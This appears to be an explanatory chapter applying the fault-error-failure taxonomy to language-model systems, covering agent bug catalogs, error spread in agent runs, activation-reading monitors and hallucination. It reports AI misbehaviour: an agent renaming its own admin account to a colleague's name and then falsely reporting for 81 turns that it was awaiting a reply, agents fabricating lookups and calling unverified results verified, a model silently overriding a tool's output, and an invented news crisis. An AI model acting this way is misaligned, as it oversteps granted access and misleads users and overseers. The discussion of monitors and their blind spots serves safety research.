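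Whether a weakness counts as an insufficiency also depends on what the system is for. If the travel company sold only train tickets within France, the same model's trouble with the date line would not be an insufficiency. Burton developed the scheme for models with a narrow task, such as detecting pedestrians, though he expects it to adapt to others. A general-purpose language model's function is so broad that almost any wrong answer could count as evidence of an insufficiency, and the term then adds little information beyond the failure rate.

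### Can a fault lie in the weights?

The programmer of numZero can point to the 1 that should be a 0. A skeptic could object that no part of a language model's weights can be singled out as the fault in this way, because each answer depends on an enormous number of weights that also contribute to correct answers. Saying that the assistant got a date wrong because it has a date-line insufficiency may only repeat that it gets such dates wrong.

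But a fault is only a "hypothesized cause", so the definition doesn't require a location. A practical place to stop looking for earlier causes is wherever someone can intervene. The model's developer might blame a shortage of Pacific itineraries in the training data. The travel company can't retrain the model, so it might blame its own decision to let the model count days instead of using a calendar program. Both can be right, because several faults can contribute to the same failure.

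These hypotheses are also testable. If the shortage of itineraries is a fault, a model trained with more of them should make fewer date-line mistakes than one trained with the same amount of other text. If the company's decision is a fault, adding the calendar program should reduce the mistakes without retraining. Anthropic tested its suspicions about the Claude Code instructions in much the same way, by removing lines and measuring the results.

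Engineers can stop a failure and wrongly conclude that they have removed its cause. The December 2024 workaround dealt with the missing token, and the engineers who later corrected the precision mismatch thought they had fixed the underlying cause. When the problem returned, they could isolate the faulty operation and show that it gave wrong results. A developer who retrains a model until it stops making date-line mistakes in the tests can't inspect the fault so directly, and the new examples may have taught the model only the routes that the tests cover.

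Finding every input that triggers a mistake is hard too. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of machine-learning failures into the same three groups of faults and applies its approach to a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. An image from outside the intended operating conditions can usually be identified as an interaction fault. Inputs that will trigger a development fault are much harder to find, especially when they resemble the training data. The evidence comes from a vision model, but language models accept an even wider variety of inputs.

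The definition therefore still holds, but the objection limits fault removal. A developer can identify a fault in the training, correct it and measure the improvement, but can't easily show that the weights are free of the problem. If researchers later trace a failure to particular weights, an analyst can locate the fault in those weights instead of in the training.

### Solid faults, elusive faults and random sampling

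Engineers usually try to confirm a fault by reproducing the failure. This works for solid faults, whose activation is reproducible, but elusive faults activate only under conditions that are hard to recreate. The compiler bug was elusive, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The deletion bug in Claude Code had a simple basic activation condition, a pause of more than an hour, but it was also hard to reproduce at first because two unrelated experiments interfered with the engineers' attempts. They needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

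Random sampling can make a failure irregular even when its fault is solid. Suppose the assistant's model gives the wrong day a 5% probability for a particular question about the date line, and the right day 95%. The question activates the fault every time, and the model computes the same probabilities every time, but the software then chooses the day at random. If p is the probability of a wrong answer on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent attempts is:

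**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If the failure occurs with probability p = 0.05 each time the question is asked, an engineer who asks it 10 times has only a 40% chance of seeing the failure, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance. An engineer who asks it three times will see nothing wrong 86% of the time, and may wrongly conclude that the customer was mistaken.

Engineers can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. But here that would hide the problem, because every test would produce the right day while 1 customer in 20 would still get the wrong one at the normal setting.

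Even with the temperature at zero, answers can vary because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A different chip or batch size can change the order of the additions in a language model. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

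Avižienis and colleagues note that running the same program again can get past an elusive development fault, whereas a solid one requires a separately designed alternative. When a model samples its answers, however, repetition can sometimes help with a solid fault too. If the wrong day has a 5% probability, a majority vote among three independent answers is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if that probability is 80%, the vote is wrong about 90% of the time, which is worse than a single answer, so the company would need the calendar program.

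### Catalogs of faults in agent software

Public bug reports give a broader view of the faults developers find in practice. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 40 popular agent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. Each project was written in Python and had more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and at least 30 reported issues. The researchers collected closed issues and accepted code changes, then used keywords, rules and a language model to filter out irrelevant ones, leaving 13,602.

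They drew a random sample of 385 in proportion to the kinds of project, such as frameworks and applications. Two of the researchers worked through the sample in batches of 25, building up the categories as they read. They ended with 34 fault types in four groups:

- System infrastructure and reliability: 155 faults, including 72 in software dependencies and installation
- Agent reasoning and control: 86 faults, such as wrong model settings and loops that don't stop
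- Context and memory: 67 faults, mostly in reading and interpreting inputs
- Tools and outside services: 62 faults

These counts add up to 370, not 385, so the proportions are approximate, but infrastructure is clearly the largest group. The most common root cause was mismatched data formats between components (101 cases), followed by changes in outside software that a project depended on (79 cases).

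Shah and colleagues also looked for symptoms that tended to accompany particular fault types. These were the five strongest links:

| Fault type | Symptom | Cases | Share of that fault type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in displaying the user interface | User interface errors | 10 | 77% |
| Failure to handle an exception | Unhandled exceptions | 18 | 67% |
| Structured data error | Data and validation errors | 28 | 61% |
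| Error in executing an agent's step | Runtime execution errors | 11 | 42% |
| Error in calling the language model | Runtime execution errors | 10 | 36% |

The strongest links are nearly true by definition, since a display defect will cause display problems. The weaker ones may be more informative. An engineer who sees a runtime error can't tell from the symptom alone whether the trouble began in the call to the model or in a later step. Shah and colleagues caution that the links don't establish causes. Their "symptoms" also include both errors and failures, which the dependability chain separates. A validation check that stops a malformed value has detected an error, while a crash in front of the user is a failure.

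Only 24 cases had strange agent behavior as their symptom, such as repeated steps or ignored instructions. This count may understate how common such behavior is, because the researchers studied problems that developers had closed or fixed in code, and developers usually can't fix the weights of a model that another company supplies. The researchers also filtered out irreproducible reports as noise, which would remove many elusive faults. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 84% said the catalog covered the faults they had met, but some asked for more on failures of meaning and on coordination between agents.

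In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied tool servers, the software that receives tool calls. They sorted 833 confirmed fault reports from 473 projects into 73 types. One example is a server that accepts a setting and then ignores it. The researchers divided their categories more finely than the agent catalog does, so the larger number of types doesn't mean that tool servers go wrong in more ways than agents. They also left out build and deployment problems, which make up much of the agent catalog. They base their definition of a fault on the 2004 taxonomy but count only defects that disrupt the service during execution, so a dormant fault wouldn't count until it caused a disruption.

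*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) sorts 407 issues from similar servers into five main categories, while Owotogbe and colleagues use eleven. The paper identifies three possible sources of faults in these systems: the server's own code, the development kits programmers use to write it, and the language model. Its catalog covers only the server's code.

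## Errors in internal state and how they spread

The error in numZero was a loop counter that held 1 instead of 0. A programmer could pause the program, read the counter and see that it was wrong. A language model system keeps its state in several places, and some are much harder to read.

### Where the state is

Suppose the travel company turns its assistant into an agent that keeps notes on customers, passes difficult cases to a second agent, and issues refunds. The table shows where its state would be and how each part could go wrong.

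| Part of the state | Example of a wrong state | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token | The model represents a customer as a business traveler, though nothing in the conversation suggests it | Someone with access to the model's internals, usually its developer |
| Context | Last year's refund policy | Anyone with the context and the current policy |
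| Stored memory | A note that the company has confirmed a bereavement, when the customer only mentioned one | Anyone who can compare the note with the original conversation |
| Messages between agents | A request with the wrong booking number | The second agent, if it looks up the booking |
| Files and outside services | Two refunds for one booking | The customer, the bank, or an agent that checks the account |

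(Activations in this sense have nothing to do with the activation of a fault.)

A context can also be wrong because something is missing. When a conversation grows too long, older text may drop out. Vinay (2025) points out in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that nothing signals this loss, so the user sees only a sudden change in behavior.

Ordinary software protects stored data with integrity checks, which confirm that an item hasn't changed since it was saved. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent's memory can pass such a check and still be wrong, because its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. If a summary changes "not checked" to "verified", the system may preserve that error exactly.

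In one cited experiment, Zhou and colleagues put faults into the messages between agents, over 29,000 runs. About a fifth of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal. Teams in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks, while teams in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3%. In the flat teams, the correct information could arrive by another path, and this kind of redundancy can keep an error harmless.

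Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't restore the outside services it has used. Suppose a payment service issues a refund but its confirmation gets lost. If the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Programmers usually prevent this by attaching a key to each request so that the service can recognize a repeat. But a model writes its request afresh each time, so if the software derives the key from the wording, the new key may not match the old one and the service may treat the repeat as a new request.

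The payment service is outside the company's system boundary, so the second refund is a failure of the company's system and not just an error within it.

### Does an activation have a right value?

Most of these states can be compared with a reference, such as the current policy or the original conversation. Activations are harder to check. We know that the counter in numZero should be 0 because we know what a correct version of the function looks like, but nobody has a correct version of a language model. A skeptic could therefore say that activations have no reference value to deviate from. When a model gives a wrong deadline, some of its activations must have led to it, but calling them an error would only restate that the answer was wrong.

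This objection doesn't apply to calculation errors. The same weights and context should produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so engineers can compare a suspect machine with a sound one. Researchers can also create such errors on purpose. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Rubey and colleagues, who altered random bits in a model's weights in 4,300 agent runs. The agents often recovered and finished the task using more resources. A few of the alterations caused semantic mistakes while the agent otherwise behaved normally.

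The harder case is a model that calculates exactly as its weights dictate and still represents something false. To find such a state without waiting for a bad answer, someone has to be able to read the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method for translating them into text. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy, cut down to its earlier layers, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the reproduction more accurate. The researchers measure success as:

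**fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reproduction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)**

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case the model replied in Russian. The method's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the model represented the language of its eventual reply well before writing in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected bad training data and found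 some examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

This case includes every step of the chain. The malformed examples were a fault in the training data and caused a fault in the weights. The representation of the user as a Russian speaker was an error, and the Russian reply was a failure. Anyone can check the prompt and see that it gave no good reason for that representation. The error also existed before the bad output, so "error" here means more than "whatever caused the failure". But the researchers chose these transcripts because the replies were wrong, so the transcripts don't show how often the model represents a user as a Russian speaker and still answers in English. An engineer would also need to know that rate to use such readings as a warning.

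A second case shows that the reference value for an internal state, like the standard for correct service, comes from the system's function. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model's instructions told it to report results accurately. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number. A separate method, which estimates how strongly different internal features affect an output, supported this account. The model's arithmetic was right, so checking it could not reveal the error. Relying on the result was an error only because the model's job included reporting what the tool returned.

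The method can also show that a state affects the output. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's state. The rhyme then often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time.

The descriptions make false claims about the text the model is reading, and further training doesn't reduce the rate of these errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims are more likely to be right when they concern broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recur across neighboring tokens. A reader can check claims about the text against the passage, but can't check a claim about what the model suspects in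 the same way. The researchers concede that there is generally no ground truth for what an activation encodes. They checked their measure of whether a model represented its situation as a test by making the situation more or less realistic, and the readings changed as expected. This is evidence that the readings are right on average, but any particular reading could still be wrong.

Other tools look for the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers and finds these steps more reliably than an earlier version did. They present the work as preliminary. Intermediate steps are promising places to look for errors because many of them have right answers. If the travel assistant has to count the days since a booking, a person can check its count against a calendar.

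A reference for every activation would require a nearly complete account of how the model works, and leading research teams have turned to other work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The skeptic is therefore right about most activations. But an activation can be wrong in the same sense as the loop counter when a tool can read a specific claim from it and the task or the prompt determines whether that claim is true.

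### Monitors that read activations

Developers have a practical reason to examine a model's internal state. They can monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but Lindsey warns that this may become less effective because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

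Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many AI monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Rare errors are difficult for any monitor. Suppose that a dangerous internal error occurs in 100 of 100,000 answers. A monitor with 90% coverage catches 90 of them and misses 10. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other answers, it flags 999 answers that don't have the error, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

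The missing reference also makes a monitor's coverage hard to measure, because an engineer needs known errors to test it on. One solution is to plant them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated auditors investigate a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and the auditors that could read descriptions of the model's activations were better at finding the cause. But a planted problem may be easier to find than an accidental one, so these tests may overstate a monitor's coverage in use.

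### How errors spread through an agent's run

Researchers can read an agent's context, messages and files without special tools, so they can follow an error from step to step. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for 81 more turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not obtained the code and its account still had the new name.

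The false belief that Alex had received the question stayed in the context, and every later turn started from it. A simple model shows why removing such an error matters. Suppose that at each step a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors never go away, about 1 run in 10 survives 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing the error, about 6 in 10 survive. These numbers are illustrative, and in practice an error may also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, inserted wrong answers into a model's history and found that its later answers became less accurate.

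To find out where errors enter real runs, Wang and colleagues, who work at Villanova University, examined 95 failed runs from two public collections. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, in which teams of agents try to answer difficult questions. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. The most important were:

- **Origin:** the earliest candidate fault whose consequences reached the final failure, with its step, its kind and the part of the state it affected.
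- **Evidence:** whether anything before the failure contradicted the mistaken belief or action. If so, the form recorded whether an agent used the evidence, acknowledged it without acting, received it without mentioning it, or never saw it.
- **Detection:** whether an agent or a tool flagged a deviation.
- **Response:** what the system did next, such as retrying or making a new plan, and whether this removed the wrong state.

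No human annotated the same runs with this form, so there is no measure of how closely a person would agree with Claude. The best available check is a comparison with the "decisive" mistake that people had already marked in each Who&When run. Without using those labels, Claude placed the origin within one step of the decisive mistake in 52 of 88 runs. It placed the origin earlier than the decisive mistake in 37 runs, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption that the decisive step was based on.

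In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agent's knowledge of its task, such as its plan or its belief about what a web page showed. The table groups the runs by what went wrong first. The last column covers only the 44 runs that Claude also labeled "incorrect verification", a term from an existing list of ways that teams of agents fail.

| Kind of origin | All failed runs | Runs labeled "incorrect verification" |
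|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 16 |
| Fabrication, such as a lookup that never happened | 25 | 16 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 | 4 |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 6 |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 0 |
| Defective task description | 4 | 2 |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 0 |

The same label therefore covers five kinds of origin, and each calls for a different check. If an agent invented a fact, the verifier should have asked for its source. If a manager passed on a garbled task, the verifier should have compared the task with the user's question, because a verifier that checked only the answer, even perfectly, would still have approved an answer to the wrong question. An engineer who knows only that verification failed doesn't know what to fix. Other labels were just as mixed, though some overlap was inevitable because Claude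 gave each run about three labels on average.

Wang and colleagues call all these origins faults. If we treat the model as a component, though, a wrong decision is already a failure of the model and has an earlier cause, perhaps in the weights. The study can't trace that cause because the logs don't record activations, but it does show where mistakes enter the run, which is what the builder of a harness needs to know.

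Errors usually enter early in a run. In the Who&When runs, the median error originated 18% of the way through, or around the ninth step of a 50-step run. The median distance from the original error to the final failure was 5.5 steps, but the longest was 126.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence that contradicted the mistake appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and didn't act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These figures come only from failed runs. Successful runs may also contain contradictory evidence, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a checker would raise if it objected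 to every contradiction.

An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, including a few where nothing had been clearly flagged. Only 4 of these responses removed any of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind the old one, so they returned to the same loop.

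Agents do sometimes recover, but the form left out most of the errors they had removed because it recorded a fault only if its consequences reached the final failure. When Claude placed the origin later than the human label did, it was usually because the agents had repaired the earlier mistake and then failed because of another one.

Claude judged that restoring the agent to a saved state from just before the error began would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the error because it lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. Even in the 35, something would first have had to detect the error and identify when it began. According to the same annotations, an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have caught the error in 70 runs. Wang and colleagues haven't rerun any of the tasks with these protections, so these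 numbers are estimates.

A simple text search, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgment, found that 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by a system called Magentic-One had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of those 25 failures, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the one whose request the filter had rejected. Anyone who uses these labels to test a method for finding the responsible agent will therefore sometimes mark correct answers as wrong.

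Both collections date from 2025, and current agents may fail less often or in different ways. Most of the tasks also ran only in test environments. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study offers almost no evidence about mistakes like the renamed account.

### Silent failures in a running system

An error can persist much longer in a personal assistant that runs for months than in an agent that answers a single question. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one such assistant, which Wu built and operates. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac, calls models from eight providers, and sends the results to its owner by chat message. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system had failed while every automated indicator still looked healthy. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours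 and 60 days.

In one incident, an error message became a news analysis:

1. Each night, a job asked a model to extract signals from about 290 notes. Some text from the web contained a malformed character, which interrupted the program while it was writing a request. The request went out incomplete.
2. The software that forwards requests rejected it with HTTP 400, the standard code for a bad request.
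3. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that the calling script read for results. The script saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" where the extracted signals should have been.
4. A second model call received these error messages, with an instruction to find signals that connected different fields. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
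5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

At step 2 the software signaled the failure, as it should have. At step 3 the logging function turned the warning into data, so when the whole system failed, it gave no signal. The most important of Wu's several repairs was a single instruction that sent log messages to the error channel instead.

Wu argues that the model behaved as it was trained to and that the fault lay in the system that fed it bad context. That explains the repair but understates the model's role. The model's task was to find signals in notes, and it would have served the user better by replying that it had received only error messages. The logging function and the model's tendency to invent a story both contributed, and Wu's repairs also included prompt warnings against fabrication.

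Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into output that is fluent and fits the context but is false. In the taxonomy's terms, it is an unsignaled content failure that looks like correct service. Wu regards it as specific to systems built on language models, but ordinary programs can do something similar, as when numZero returns a plausible 0. One of Wu's four examples came mostly from a simple text filter, which presented leftover headings as a weekly review after a model call had failed. In the Hugging Face case, the model added a story that hid the evidence, whereas the user would probably have recognized a page of HTTP errors as a malfunction.

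Only 4 of the 22 incidents were of this kind. The largest group, 8 incidents, involved forgotten steps or diagnostic tools that didn't work. In the 60-day incident, the operating system was blocking both backups to an external disk and the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

A state can be wrong even when everything written in it is true. In the 13-hour incident, the agent noted in a file called HEARTBEAT.md that it had finished a task. The surrounding software reserved that filename. If the file contained any text, the model had to reply with a short code whenever nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies, although each component was working as designed.

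Wu estimates that a person reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of them, partly because a problem that a test caught would never have become a silent incident. Wu's review of the first 15 incidents is more telling. The automated checks that existed beforehand couldn't have fully prevented any of them, while the checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 if they happened again. Checks can also fail silently. Wu found that 67 of them had been running no code for months, but only after deliberately breaking something and seeing that a new check raised no alarm.

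These proportions come from one system over eight weeks, and its owner read its output unusually carefully. Wu and Claude, which had helped build the system, classified the incidents without independent annotators. The collection also includes only failures that someone eventually noticed, so others may have stayed silent for longer than 60 days.

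## Fabrication

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Most people would call this a hallucination, but they might mean the false citation, the state inside the model that produced it, or the weakness that training left in the model.

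Writers use "hallucination" for faults, errors and failures. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies it to confident false answers, which are failures. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also starts from false output but later calls hallucination an "innate limitation", which is closer to a fault. In *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a model that knowingly states a falsehood is lying, not hallucinating, so applying the word requires knowing something about the model's internal state. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) uses the word more broadly and counts flattery as a kind of hallucination.

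The Karpathy citation is a useful case because the researchers also examined the model's internals. A student might ask the same question and copy the answer into an essay.

| Link | In this case | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Weights that let a familiar name stand in for a known answer | The model's developer, by changing the training |
| Error | Activations that mark the answer as known, although the model goes on to name the wrong paper | Someone who can read the activations |
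| Failure | A false citation with no warning | The application's developer, by checking the paper's authors before the answer goes out |
| External fault for the essay | The citation in the student's notes | The student, by looking the paper up |

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of the fault in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining, the first stage of training, would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training data were true.

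Imagine a test made up half of valid statements from the training data and half of plausible false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. Let E be the number of plausible false statements and V the number of valid ones. The model's verdict on a statement is "valid" if its probability is above 1/E, and "false" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

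**rate of false statements ≥ 2 × share of wrong verdicts − V/E − δ**

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements it rates as valid and how often such statements occur in the text it is learning to imitate. Pretraining keeps δ small because, whenever there is a gap, rescaling some of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

The factor of 2 comes from examining both kinds of misclassification. If the model classifies a false statement as valid, it produces that statement with a probability above 1/E, but the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test because all the false statements split half of the test equally. If the model classifies a valid statement as false, it gives that statement very little probability. But a calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. Few of the possible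 low-probability statements are valid, so most of that output is false.

A birthday question has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If 10% of the verdicts are wrong and δ is 0.01, the rate of false answers is at least 0.2 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 18%.

Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a name to a date. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many a model will get wrong using a method from Alan Turing. In this method, the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. A pretrained model should get at least roughly that share wrong. The exact bound subtracts a few small terms and is about 18% with 100 million training examples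 and perfect calibration.

None of this explains the Karpathy citation, because the paper is so famous that its authors' names must appear in the training data many times. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) concluded that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear repeatedly, such as references to books and articles. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model may be a poor way of storing such facts. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If they're right, invented citations come from a functional insufficiency.

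Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models receive text as tokens, not letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The fault can be in the context rather than the weights. In one case, error messages there led a model to describe a Hugging Face crisis.

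### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Cossio presents a proof that every language model must hallucinate. For any computable model, a mathematician can go through the model's outputs and choose a different "correct" answer to each question. The resulting set of correct answers differs from the model's answers in infinitely many places.

But the proof allows only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" generally counts as wrong. It therefore establishes that no model can answer everything correctly, which is a weaker claim than that models must make things up. Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample to the stronger claim, a program that has a calculator and a fixed database of answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never fabricate, but it would be much less useful than a language model. It would also be badly calibrated in their sense,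 because it wouldn't imitate ordinary text.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Later stages of training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. In 2025 they examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer.

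On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer mistakes, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering. Call this threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right:

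**expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)**

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version. At confidence 0.6, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess would have an expected score of +0.6.

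| Confidence | Right or wrong (t = 0) | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question and adding it to the main benchmarks, because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

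In 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple protection in which a model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary grading, the protection reduced wrong answers but also cost every model between 3 and 13 points of accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the protection improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers and didn't abstain.)

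This supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't measure how much benchmark grading has contributed to fabrication in current models. Stating the rule wasn't enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the protection, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains sensibly under a stated rule may still guess when a customer asks a question without one.

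A scoring rule that rewards guessing is a development fault, but the people who can remove it include benchmark designers, who may never modify the model's weights.

### The state behind the citation

The Anthropic researchers published their account of the Karpathy answer in March 2025. They broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and estimated how the features influenced each other.

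The researchers first asked the model a simpler question, which sport Michael Batkin plays. It replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features seemed to be active by default whenever the model acted as an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the model was asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the refusal.

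To test this explanation, the researchers changed the features directly:

- Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.
- Weakening those features in the Jordan question sometimes made the model reply with words that suggested uncertainty.
- Strengthening the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question was not enough to cause a refusal.

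When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined to name one. After the experimenters strengthened the "known answer" features, it made one up. In the Karpathy question, some of these features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the experimenters substantially weakened them, the model refused to answer.

The familiarity of Karpathy's name seems to have activated the model's "known answer" features. Their activation was the error, since the model had no correct paper ready to name.

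However, the account rests on four prompts, and only the Karpathy question produced a fabrication without intervention. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Other fabrications could result from a different error.

Other work supports the general idea. In *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had already found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognizes an athlete or a film, and used them to make a model refuse questions about entities it knew. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a study of a Polish model, reports that such interventions can suppress an abstention as easily as cause one. It also warns that a system that refuses whenever a name seems unfamiliar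 will refuse more often when asked about obscure people and things. Such a system probably wouldn't have stopped the Karpathy citation, because his name was familiar.

### What the reader receives

The student who reads the citation experiences an unsignaled content failure. Checking that the paper exists wouldn't help, because the paper is real; a program would have to compare the authors too. An existence check would work better on ChatGPT's answer to a question that Kalai and colleagues asked about Kalai's own dissertation. ChatGPT gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which isn't the dissertation's title.

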